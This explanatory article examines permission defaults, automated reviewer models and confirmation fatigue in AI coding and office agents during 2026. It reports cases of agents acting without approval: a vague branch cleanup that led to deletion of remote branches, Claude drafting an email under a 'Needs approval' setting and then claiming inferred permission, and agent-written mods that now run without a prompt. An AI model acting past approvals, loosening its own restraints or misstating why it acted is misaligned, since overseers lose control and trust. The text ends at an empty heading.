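# How default autonomy settings in AI agents change over time and how users respond to confirmation prompts

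## What a permission setting does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools might be a file editor, a web browser, an email account or a shell, which runs typed commands. Because an agent can delete files as well as explain how to delete them, vendors build in a permission setting that determines which actions run immediately and which wait for a person's approval. The default is the setting the vendor chose, and it applies unless the user changes it.

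Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally requested approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called that a safe default, but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Most new interactive sessions now start in a mode where a second AI model approves actions instead. Whether such a change makes agents safer or more dangerous depends partly on how carefully people were reading the requests before. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, chiefly Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

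### One request, followed through the loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and the software around it, which Anthropic calls the harness. The harness supplies the tools, runs them and checks permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action for the harness to carry out. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

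Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." In git, a program for tracking versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work. Local branches are stored on the developer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues share. The user didn't specify which kind they meant or how old a branch had to be. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete the matches.

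That took at least two tool calls. Listing branches changes nothing, so the software can do it without asking and return the list to the model, but the deletion needs a decision. Anthropic's guide for developers describes a fixed series of checks that Claude Code applies to each tool call. Hooks, which are small programs the user has attached, run first. The software then checks for rules that forbid particular actions or require a prompt for them. Next it applies the permission mode, the general setting for the session, and then looks for allow-rules, which are standing permissions for a class of tool calls. If none of these checks decides whether the call can run, the software shows a permission prompt, and a person approves or rejects that one call.

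The deletion runs, is blocked, or waits for an answer. In each case the model eventually receives the result as text, and a rejection doesn't end the task. According to Anthropic, the model typically responds to one by trying a different approach or reporting that it couldn't proceed.

Before it requested any deletion, the model could have asked the user a question, for example whether they meant local or remote branches. Permission settings mostly don't control whether the model asks such questions. Auto mode, described below, is a partial exception because it also nudges the model to keep working without asking for clarification. By the time a permission prompt appears, the agent has already decided what the request means, and the user sees a finished command.

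### The modes, from least to most freedom

Claude Code has the most finely graded settings among the well-documented products. The table shows how each setting handles the branch deletion, based on the definitions in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Setting | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the branch deletion |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ask every time ("Manual") | Reading files and other read-only actions | A prompt appears |
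| Approve file edits automatically | The above, plus edits and common file commands inside the project folder | A prompt appears, because this is a change on a server |
| Either of these plus allow-rules | The above, plus anything that matches a rule | It runs if a rule covers the command |
| Automated review ("auto mode") | Routine actions, plus whatever a second model lets through | The second model should block it |
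| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | It runs |

Users add allow-rules on top of a mode, and these rules vary widely in how much they allow. A rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, or it might cover any command beginning with "python", which is close to unlimited because a Python program can delete files or contact servers. Claude Code sets aside such broad rules when a session enters auto mode, since they would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the review.

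Allow-rules have no effect in bypass mode, which surprises some users. A developer who allows only file reading and then turns on bypass mode has not restricted the agent to reading files. Rules that forbid an action still apply, and so do a few built-in checks, though none of these checks protects a remote branch. One of them covers commands that would delete the user's whole home directory, but another switch turns it off.

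Automated review replaces the approver with a second model. Anthropic says auto mode would stop the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for Codex.

A setting with fewer prompts doesn't always give the agent more freedom. Claude Code also has a "don't ask" mode, which refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user. An agent in this mode never interrupts anyone, but it can do fairly little. Developers use it for unattended jobs where they have listed in advance exactly what the agent may do.

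A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. It is separate from the permission mode, which governs whether the agent stops to ask, and users can combine it with any of the modes above. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists them as separate settings, "sandbox mode" and "approval policy", and users can switch off prompts under every sandbox mode. With prompts off, a read-only sandbox restricts Codex to looking at files, while Codex with no sandbox can do anything the user's account can do. A usage log would show both as sessions with zero prompts.

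Codex would therefore handle the branch deletion differently. Under its usual local settings, commands have no network access, so a command to delete branches on a server would need to go outside the sandbox, which would trigger a request for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a reviewer agent can answer such requests instead of the user, without changing the sandbox.

Agents outside coding may offer far fewer steps. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including chatbots connected to other services and an agent that operates a web browser. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In its browser-operating mode, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. The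 researchers saw products drifting toward one of two extremes, either a lot of control with many prompts or little control with few prompts.

### Five roles for the user

Product modes differ in name and detail, so researchers have looked for a scale that fits any agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed one based on the role left to the user. The paper illustrates the scale with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same throughout, and one request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

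- **Operator.** The user plans the work and does the searching. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when the user wants it to.
- **Collaborator.** The two divide up the tasks and work in parallel, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the research, and comes back to the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further.
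- **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it meets something it can't resolve alone, such as a login page, or needs a sign-off on a consequential action. It chooses a format for the report and merely asks for confirmation.
- **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The same agent appears at all five levels, which shows that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from the model's capability. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but hardly any power to do harm. In much the same way, a permission mode sets an agent's autonomy, while a sandbox limits its agency.

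The roles don't exactly match the product modes. A person using Manual mode resembles an approver because the agent does the planning, but the agent also stops for many actions that aren't consequential. Bypass mode is close to the observer role, except that a Claude Code user can still interrupt and redirect the agent at any time.

The scale has caught on nonetheless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts it and places it in a tradition that began with a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Developers seem to find it harder to use. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried the five roles in a pilot survey. Participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale from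 close supervision to independent work. Among the 203 developers in the final survey, autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of task. That makes it hard to assign a level to a product without knowing who is using it.

### Two errors and two rates

Any permission setting can stop the agent for something the user would have allowed, or let through something the user never authorised. Bypass mode removes nearly all the interruptions but lets unauthorised actions through. Manual mode prevents nearly all unauthorised actions but interrupts often, provided the user reads the prompts. Automated review faces the same trade-off. Anthropic counts safe actions that its reviewer blocks as false positives and dangerous ones that it lets through as false negatives, and reports that reducing one tends to increase the other.

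The errors aren't equally harmful, and the difference depends on the action's blast radius, meaning how much damage it can do and how hard that damage is to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that no such copy exists for changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems. A prompt before a file edit therefore adds very little protection, while a prompt before a deletion on a shared server may be well worth the interruption.

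The *approval rate* is the share of all permission prompts that users approve, whether the action is safe or dangerous. The *catch rate*, which is easily confused with it, is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops.

Suppose three developers each see 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are dangerous. The first reads every prompt, approves the 980 safe ones and rejects the rest, so the approval rate is 98% and the catch rate is 100%. The second approves everything, so the approval rate is 100% and the catch rate is zero. The third rejects 30 safe commands because they use tools the developer doesn't like, but approves all 20 dangerous ones. This developer's approval rate is 97%, lower than the first developer's, but the catch rate is also zero.

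The general relation is simple. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *a* the share of safe prompts that the user approves, and *c* the catch rate. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × (1 − *c*)

If *a* stays fixed, going from catching no dangerous prompts to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by exactly *d*. When 2% of prompts are dangerous, the drop is two percentage points, and ordinary differences in taste could easily hide it.

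Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in Claude Code in March 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users approve by reflex, while granting that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The percentage alone doesn't show that users approve by reflex, because an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are clearly willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they'd like a different design, and a routine command gives them much less to disagree with. Anthropic's direct measurement of the catch rate is stronger evidence. Of 1,053 paid testers shown a clearly dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) rejected it.

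### Three ways an agent comes to act without asking

When agents start doing more on their own, there are three possible explanations, and they often get lumped together.

A vendor may change the default mode. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, though users who had already set their own default kept it. A vendor can also change what a mode allows without changing the default. For example, Anthropic has added to the list of actions that auto mode blocks in successive versions of the software.

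Users may have already changed the setting. By June 2026, before Anthropic changed the default, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many confirmation prompts had therefore already stopped appearing, so any before-and-after comparison that assumes everyone used to approve each action by hand has the wrong baseline.

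The model may also be doing more under a setting that nobody has changed. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. A developer might have chosen automatic approval of file edits a year ago and left it on. If the older model changed two files per request and the current one changes forty, unreviewed edits per request have increased twentyfold, though neither the developer nor the vendor has made a new decision about permissions. In Manual mode, the same growth would produce more prompts.

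Some changes in permission mode involve both the user's choice and the vendor's. Claude Code can add the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to a permission prompt for a shell command. The user chooses it, but the vendor decided to offer it when the user most wants the prompts to stop. A count of sessions by permission mode would record the switch but not what led to it, and it would miss the developer with the forty edited files altogether.

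## How product defaults moved from asking to acting

Anthropic made automated review the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in August and September 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April, but users had to turn it on. The table gives the earliest and latest defaults on record for each product. The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's documentation, and the ChatGPT entries come from tests that Michael and Roesner ran in May and June. The Cowork and Codex entries draw on both documentation and tests. Pro and Max are Anthropic's subscriptions for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations.

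| Product | Earliest default on record | Latest default on record | Date of change |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code, interactive, on Pro, Max and Team | Asks before each file write and shell command | Automated review | August 14, 2026 |
| Claude Code, interactive, on Enterprise, API accounts and cloud providers | Same | Automated review | September 25–28, 2026 |
| Claude Code, unattended runs | Refuses whatever would need approval | Same | Automated review for some runs, September 29 to October 16, 2026 |
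| Claude Cowork on Pro, Max and Team | Asks | Automated review | Late October 2026 |
| Claude Cowork on Enterprise | Asks | Asks | None by late October 2026 |
| Codex | Works inside a sandbox, asks before leaving it | Same | None by June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks before every action covered by a permission | Same | Observed once, in May–June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its browser | Same | Observed once, in May–June 2026 |

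### Claude Code's change of default

When Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for Team customers on March 24, 2026, Claude Code still had its original default of asking for approval every time. Developers could already skip all the prompts with bypass mode, which Anthropic warned against using outside an isolated environment. Anthropic recommended isolation for auto mode too, because the model that reviews actions might still let some risky ones through. In the desktop app, auto mode was off by default.

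Anthropic then spent several months making auto mode available to more people without making it anyone's default. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to customers who use its models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, though they had to set an opt-in variable first. Auto mode became generally available on July 10, and Anthropic removed the opt-in for cloud customers that month. Around the same time, it renamed the mode that prompts users every time from "default" to "Manual". Manual is no longer the default for most people, but configuration files still accept the old name, so setting the permission mode to `default` selects Manual.

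Anthropic changed the default on August 14, a week after announcing the change. New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Claude Code showed a notice the first time this happened. Many people who had saved a different mode got a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the extra text that the reviewing model processes. It justified the new default with tests in which auto mode stopped more dangerous actions than people did.

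Anthropic also changed its advice about isolation. By September, it listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None" and described a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence. Bypass mode still required a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one. In about six months, auto mode had gone from something to try in isolation to the normal way of working on a developer's own laptop. This may matter as much as the change of default, since a dangerous action that the reviewer misses can do far more damage without isolation. Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

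Enterprise plans got the new default later than Anthropic had planned. In August, Anthropic expected to extend auto mode to Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud providers within about a month, after giving administrators time to review the change. In late September, its documentation still listed Manual as the starting mode for all of them. On September 25, it switched interactive sessions that ran through cloud providers or had telemetry turned off. On September 28, it switched terminal sessions and sessions in the VS Code editor "on every plan and provider". The rollout finished just over seven weeks after the August announcement.

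Some users still start in Manual mode, including those in organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also falls back to Manual if an administrator has disabled auto mode, if the chosen model is too old to support it, or if Anthropic has temporarily turned it off remotely. The new default for all plans arrived with version 2.1.283, so an Enterprise customer that keeps its developers on an older release may still have the old default. If a project's shared settings file requests bypass mode, the session starts in Manual instead.

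Claude Code can also run unattended, for example as one step in an automated build. These runs default to Manual mode. Since nobody is there to approve anything, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. On September 29, Anthropic made auto mode the default for unattended runs that went through an outside cloud provider or had telemetry off. It reversed this on October 16 without giving a reason in the changelog. The interactive default didn't change back, so the agent now has more freedom by default when a person is present than when nobody is.

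### Tighter and looser rules within each mode

A session's default behaviour depends on both its starting mode and what that mode allows, which Anthropic keeps changing. Several of these changes added prompts. In June, Claude Code began prompting the user before the agent wrote to certain files that can run code, even in the mode that otherwise approves file edits automatically. One example is the startup file that a shell reads whenever it opens, which an agent could edit to make a command run the next time the developer opens a terminal. In October, Anthropic also narrowed the set of shell commands that run without a prompt, removing pyright, which checks Python code for errors, and some forms of `ps`, which lists running programs.

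The July release that introduced the name Manual also changed what happens when the agent asks the user a question. Previously, if the user didn't answer, the dialog could close by itself and the agent would carry on. Now the dialog waits unless the user has set a time limit. This change affects whether an agent acts on a guess while the user is away, but not how tool calls are approved.

Auto mode still prompts the user in some cases. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside the project's folders, Claude Code asks whether to allow it. The user can allow such reads from then on, block them permanently, or decide on that one read only. Users can also write rules that require a prompt for particular actions, even in auto mode. For example, a user can require a prompt before every upload to a shared code repository and let the reviewer handle the rest.

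Other changes removed prompts without letting the agent do more. On November 3, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web request or shell command sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal that covered a much narrower set of commands, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop to wait for an answer. It had made a similar change in October for dangerous deletions in bypass mode. Claude Code used to ask the user about these deletions in the desktop app and VS Code, but now it refuses the command at once and suggests that the agent rewrite it.

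Anthropic has also replaced some refusals with confirmation prompts. In Slack, the workplace messaging app, Claude used to refuse certain actions on connected services because it had no way to get approval there. Since October 14 it can show the user a private card with the choices "Allow once" and "Deny". Claude can now do more in Slack, but only because it asks for approval more often. Anyone measuring autonomy by counting prompts would wrongly conclude that the new refusals increased it and the Slack cards reduced it.

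One change in November clearly loosened the rules. On October 1, Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can change how Claude Code itself behaves. The agent can write mods, and at first Claude Code asked the user before turning on one that the agent had written during a session. Since November 9, Claude Code has turned these mods on without asking in auto mode and bypass mode. Tool calls made by any mod no longer trigger a prompt either, even if the user has written a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action still apply, as do an organisation's policies. The November change probably deserves the closest attention of any since August, because it lets an agent modify, without a person's approval, the software that is supposed to restrain it.

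### From the coding agent to the other Claude apps

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work such as preparing reports and spreadsheets, and it is built on the same approach as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date its first preview to January 12, 2026 and its general release to April 9. At first it ran only on the user's computer, inside a virtual machine. In July, Anthropic added web and phone access, which lets a task continue after the user closes their laptop.

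When Michael and Roesner tried Cowork in early summer, it relied on the user to approve actions. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*, new tasks on those plans now start in "Automatically approve", while tasks on Enterprise plans start in "Manually approve" unless an administrator changes the setting. Anthropic has said it will email Enterprise administrators before it changes their default. An Enterprise employee might therefore have automated review in Claude Code and manual approval in Cowork under the same subscription.

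Cowork is stricter about connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as email or a company's customer records. By default, members on Team and Enterprise plans can't permanently approve a connector tool that can change data. They have to approve it again for each task, and Cowork ignores any permanent approvals they saved earlier. Tools that only read data are exempt only if the connector labels them as read-only. Most connectors that organisations build for themselves lack these labels, so Cowork requires approval for every tool on them.

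In November 2025, months before auto mode existed, Anthropic added an option called "Follow a plan" to Claude in Chrome, its browser extension. The user approves a plan once, and the agent then carries out the whole workflow within the plan's limits without asking again. In October 2026, Anthropic tightened the extension's behavior for people who use it from VS Code. The agent now asks before browser actions in every session, unless the user has allowed the site for that session.

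Developers who build their own agents on Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service, start with a different default. Since November 4, Claude Code's setup guide has given a new agent's built-in tools a policy called "Judge risky actions", the same default as in Anthropic's web console. Developers have to say so if they want these tools to run without any review. This default is looser than asking a person every time but stricter than running everything unchecked, the other option the guide mentions.

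### OpenAI's Codex

In March 2026, Codex already ran in a sandbox that had no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. The sandbox typically covered only the current project folder, and most actions inside it ran without approval. Codex could therefore do some things unprompted for which Claude Code would have requested approval at the time. A switch to automated review like Anthropic's would have changed less for Codex users, since it would affect only requests to act outside the sandbox.

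OpenAI automated those requests first. It announced the reviewer on April 23 in *Auto-review is a new mode that lets Codex work longer* (2026). OpenAI reported that sessions with auto-review stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

With a difference that large, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer is on by default. In early May it was off, and *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) explained that Codex sent every eligible prompt to the user unless the configuration file named the reviewer instead. Michael and Roesner also found auto-review off by default a few weeks later. On August 7, OpenAI released a version with a new option, `--approve-for-me`. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) described it as a way to hand approvals to the reviewer without editing the configuration file. The option would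 be of little use if the reviewer were already the default, so auto-review was probably still optional in August. The same version also blocked the use of credentials in code repositories that the user hasn't marked as trusted.

OpenAI's own staff use Codex under different settings from the public default. *Running Codex safely* describes an internal configuration that turns auto-review on and requires a sandbox, which either restricts Codex to reading or lets it write only in approved folders. Codex can reach the network destinations OpenAI expects it to need, but unfamiliar ones require approval. Anthropic also uses automated review internally, with auto mode as the default for its own Claude Code work. Only Anthropic is known to have made automated review the default for customers.

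### How the settings worked in practice

Release notes are good evidence of what a vendor intended to change, but a setting may not behave as its label suggests. Michael and Roesner tested this from the user's side on two companies' products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. They checked how a user could set permissions and whether the agent then followed them. They judged this mainly by what the agent did, though for Claude they could also inspect the tool calls recorded in the browser.

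The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created a draft email without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's record of the call shows that the software had marked it as not requiring approval. The researchers concluded that an automated reviewer sometimes decided whether approval was needed, without telling the user. They found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool or removing access to it.

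This happened well before Anthropic announced a new default for its apps. If the researchers are right about the cause, some Claude users already had automated review while their settings described something else. Drafting an email carries little risk, since someone still has to send it, so skipping the prompt may have been sensible. But the label was misleading, and a user who relied on it would have misjudged what the agent could do without asking.

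Once a user had given Cowork access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without access, but older sessions in the history still had it if the user reopened them. Codex had a clear switch that let users turn off auto-review at any time. The switch covered every tool in the session, however, so a user couldn't have the reviewer approve shell commands while personally approving emails.

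ChatGPT varied most between its own modes. In agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, it freely did things that required permission elsewhere in ChatGPT, including opening a Gmail account. In another test, the researchers explicitly asked ChatGPT to send an email that read like an attempt to hijack an AI model, but it refused, citing OpenAI's automated safety checks.

Michael and Roesner found that when the commercial agents didn't ask the user, they tended to rely on automated decisions that users could barely see or control. The researchers also reviewed 21 permission systems, mostly from academic research. None combined low user effort, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 systems clearly did.

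The study describes one moment, more than two months before Anthropic changed its default, so it can't show which way products were moving. It also covers only two companies, whose software the researchers couldn't inspect. But it shows that a strict default in one mode is little guide to the defaults in other modes, even within a single product. When the researchers tested ChatGPT's agent mode, its browser had no approval setting to relax, so the mode hadn't drifted from asking to acting.

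### How general the change is

A general shift toward looser defaults would involve several vendors and several kinds of agent. Anthropic's record comes closest to this. The company introduced automated review in its coding agent and then made it the default there, first for individuals and small teams and later for large organisations. Within about ten weeks of first making it the default, the company was extending automated review to office work.

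The evidence for an industry-wide drift is much weaker. OpenAI built a comparable automated reviewer and used it internally, but when Codex's public default was last directly observed, in June, users approved requests themselves. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about everything at that time. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly agree that automated review is good enough to offer, but there's no evidence that OpenAI has made it the default. Other coding agents, such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, have their own permission settings, which can't be inferred from Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices.

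Anthropic has loosened its defaults most where a developer works interactively on code, and much less where an agent runs alone or can change records in a company's other systems. Claude Code still blocks unapproved actions when it runs unattended, and Cowork still prompts Enterprise users for approval. On Team and Enterprise plans, connector tools that can change data need new approval for each task.

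## Why permissions widen

Users were loosening Claude Code's permissions themselves well before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that by early 2026, when manual approval was still the default, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, approving nothing by hand. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

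Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Individual users may not have changed their habits this much. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been keen on automation from the start. Some of the rise could come from the absence of lighter users at high session counts.

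Anthropic found that by June, 62% of users had loosened their permissions, either by using bypass mode or by clicking "don't ask again" on a shell command. That month, 49.5% of active command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures combine mild and drastic choices. The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for the command that runs a project's tests and people who never leave bypass mode. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have rules allowing any shell command, and another 43% have rules covering an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't specify whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they refer to users with rules, about 24% of active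 users had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had done so.

### Earned trust and the wish to be left alone

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a sign of growing trust. On this view, new users check every step because they don't yet know what the agent gets wrong. Later they let it work, watch, and step in when there is a problem. The gradual rise in automatic approval fits this account. So does the rise in interruptions, since users who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. Anthropic also found that the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic employees doubled between August and December 2025, which gave those employees some reason to trust it more. Over the same period, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

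The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. The agent therefore still sometimes consults users who turn off permission prompts. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

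The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. A user in Manual mode can stop a bad action by rejecting the prompt, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Switching to automatic approval would therefore raise the interruption rate even if the user watched as closely as before, or somewhat less closely. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

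Users' reasons for interrupting agents don't show whether they notice dangerous commands. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by apparent cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came when the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Preventing damage wasn't a common reason, although some of the corrections may have prevented some. Most of these interruptions look like steering the work, which a person can do well without recognizing that a command is dangerous.

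The other explanation is that users want the prompts to stop. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated "babysitting approval prompts", but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had begun building an automated reviewer before Anthropic released one. His reviewer approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Anthropic says that at Gusto, a software company for small businesses, permission fatigue had been pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

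The breadth of the allow-rules also suggests that users want fewer prompts. A developer who had come to trust the agent with tests could allow only the test command. A rule allowing every Python command makes more sense as a way to get rid of prompts, although some users probably don't realise how much it permits.

Some of the engineers who disliked prompts still kept them where mistakes would be serious. Vorwerck reports that Zhou goes back to approving by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, does the same for work on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most.

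Following the same users over time would provide better evidence. If trust drives the change, people should loosen their settings after a run of good results and tighten them again after the agent damages something. If impatience drives it, they should loosen them after a burst of prompts, and the quality of the agent's work should matter much less. Trusting users would also likely keep requiring approval for actions that could cause widespread damage, while impatient ones would write blanket approval rules.

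Researchers could test the monitoring claim by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in sessions with automatic approval, then recording how many experienced users interrupt it before it finishes. The switch to auto mode offers another test, because it removed most prompts without making the agent more trustworthy. A sharp drop in bypass sessions after the switch would suggest that many people had used bypass mode more to avoid prompts than to give the agent unlimited freedom.

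Both explanations may need adjusting outside software. Developers can test code before releasing it. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output can take as much expertise as producing it. Monitoring also works badly for an agent that sends emails, because the message has already been sent by the time the user sees a mistake.

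### What pushes vendors toward looser settings

Every confirmation prompt delays the user immediately, and the user knows who is responsible for the delay. The harm it might prevent is rare, may surface weeks later, and may fall on somebody else, such as a customer whose data leaks. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API as apparently irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, but a user could approve a hundred in a row without encountering an apparently irreversible one.

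The trade-off can be written out. Let *d* again be the share of prompts that are dangerous and *c* the catch rate. Let *k* be the cost of answering a prompt and *H* the cost of the damage when a dangerous action goes through. A prompt is worth showing if:

*d* × *c* × *H* > *k*

Suppose that answering a prompt takes 15 seconds and one prompt in 10,000 is for a dangerous command. If the user catches every dangerous command, prompts save time overall when the average disaster would take more than about 42 hours of work to fix. If the user catches only 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the average disaster would have to take more than 300 hours to fix. Users who approve carelessly therefore benefit less from prompts, and they are partly right to see their own prompts as a waste of time.

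Answering confirmation prompts takes up a lot of time because people use these tools so much. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in it. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, at 15 seconds each, loses 25 minutes. Vendors will hear about this lost time from almost every customer, but they will rarely hear about a disaster that a prompt prevented, because customers have little to report when nothing goes wrong.

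#### Longer tasks

A confirmation prompt takes fifteen seconds to answer when the user is sitting at the screen. If the agent asks for approval ten minutes after the user has gone to bed, the same prompt halts work for the whole night. Zhou described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). One unanswered prompt early in the run could have left him with none.

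Agents were already working for longer before auto mode existed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Because the increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic concluded that better models weren't the only cause. It described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. For comparison, it cited an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic noted that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent runs.

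Vendors can see the gap between what a model can do and what users let it do as an opportunity to sell more of its capabilities. But a model with a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks fails at half of them, and permission settings have to account for those failures.

Long tasks also contain too many steps for a person to approve each one. In the developer interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

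Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This is a correlation reported by the vendor, so it doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic published the figure on August 7, a week before the default changed, when people had auto mode only if they or their employer had chosen it. Those early users may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic. Pull request counts also don't measure size or quality. The claim that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode has the same weakness, although removing most prompts would almost certainly lengthen those stretches to some degree. Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing Team customers, who got the new default on August 14, with Enterprise customers, who still had to opt in at that point.

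#### Competition

Vendors advertise how rarely their agents stop. OpenAI promoted its reviewer for Codex by saying that the agent stopped to ask a person roughly 200 times less often, and Anthropic advertises its ninefold increase. A company whose agent still asked about every command would look slow by comparison, even if its users came to less harm. Developers can also switch between coding agents fairly easily, since their code stays in the same files.

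The evidence that this pressure changed any default is circumstantial. Anthropic and OpenAI released their automated reviewers within a month of each other, but both were responding to the same complaints from users. Competition can also push toward caution. When Anthropic announced the new default, it published an outside evaluation in which auto mode resisted malicious instructions better than Codex's reviewer did. Companies can advertise this resistance more easily than they can advertise that users read prompts carefully, because they can measure it with a test.

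#### Approvals as data

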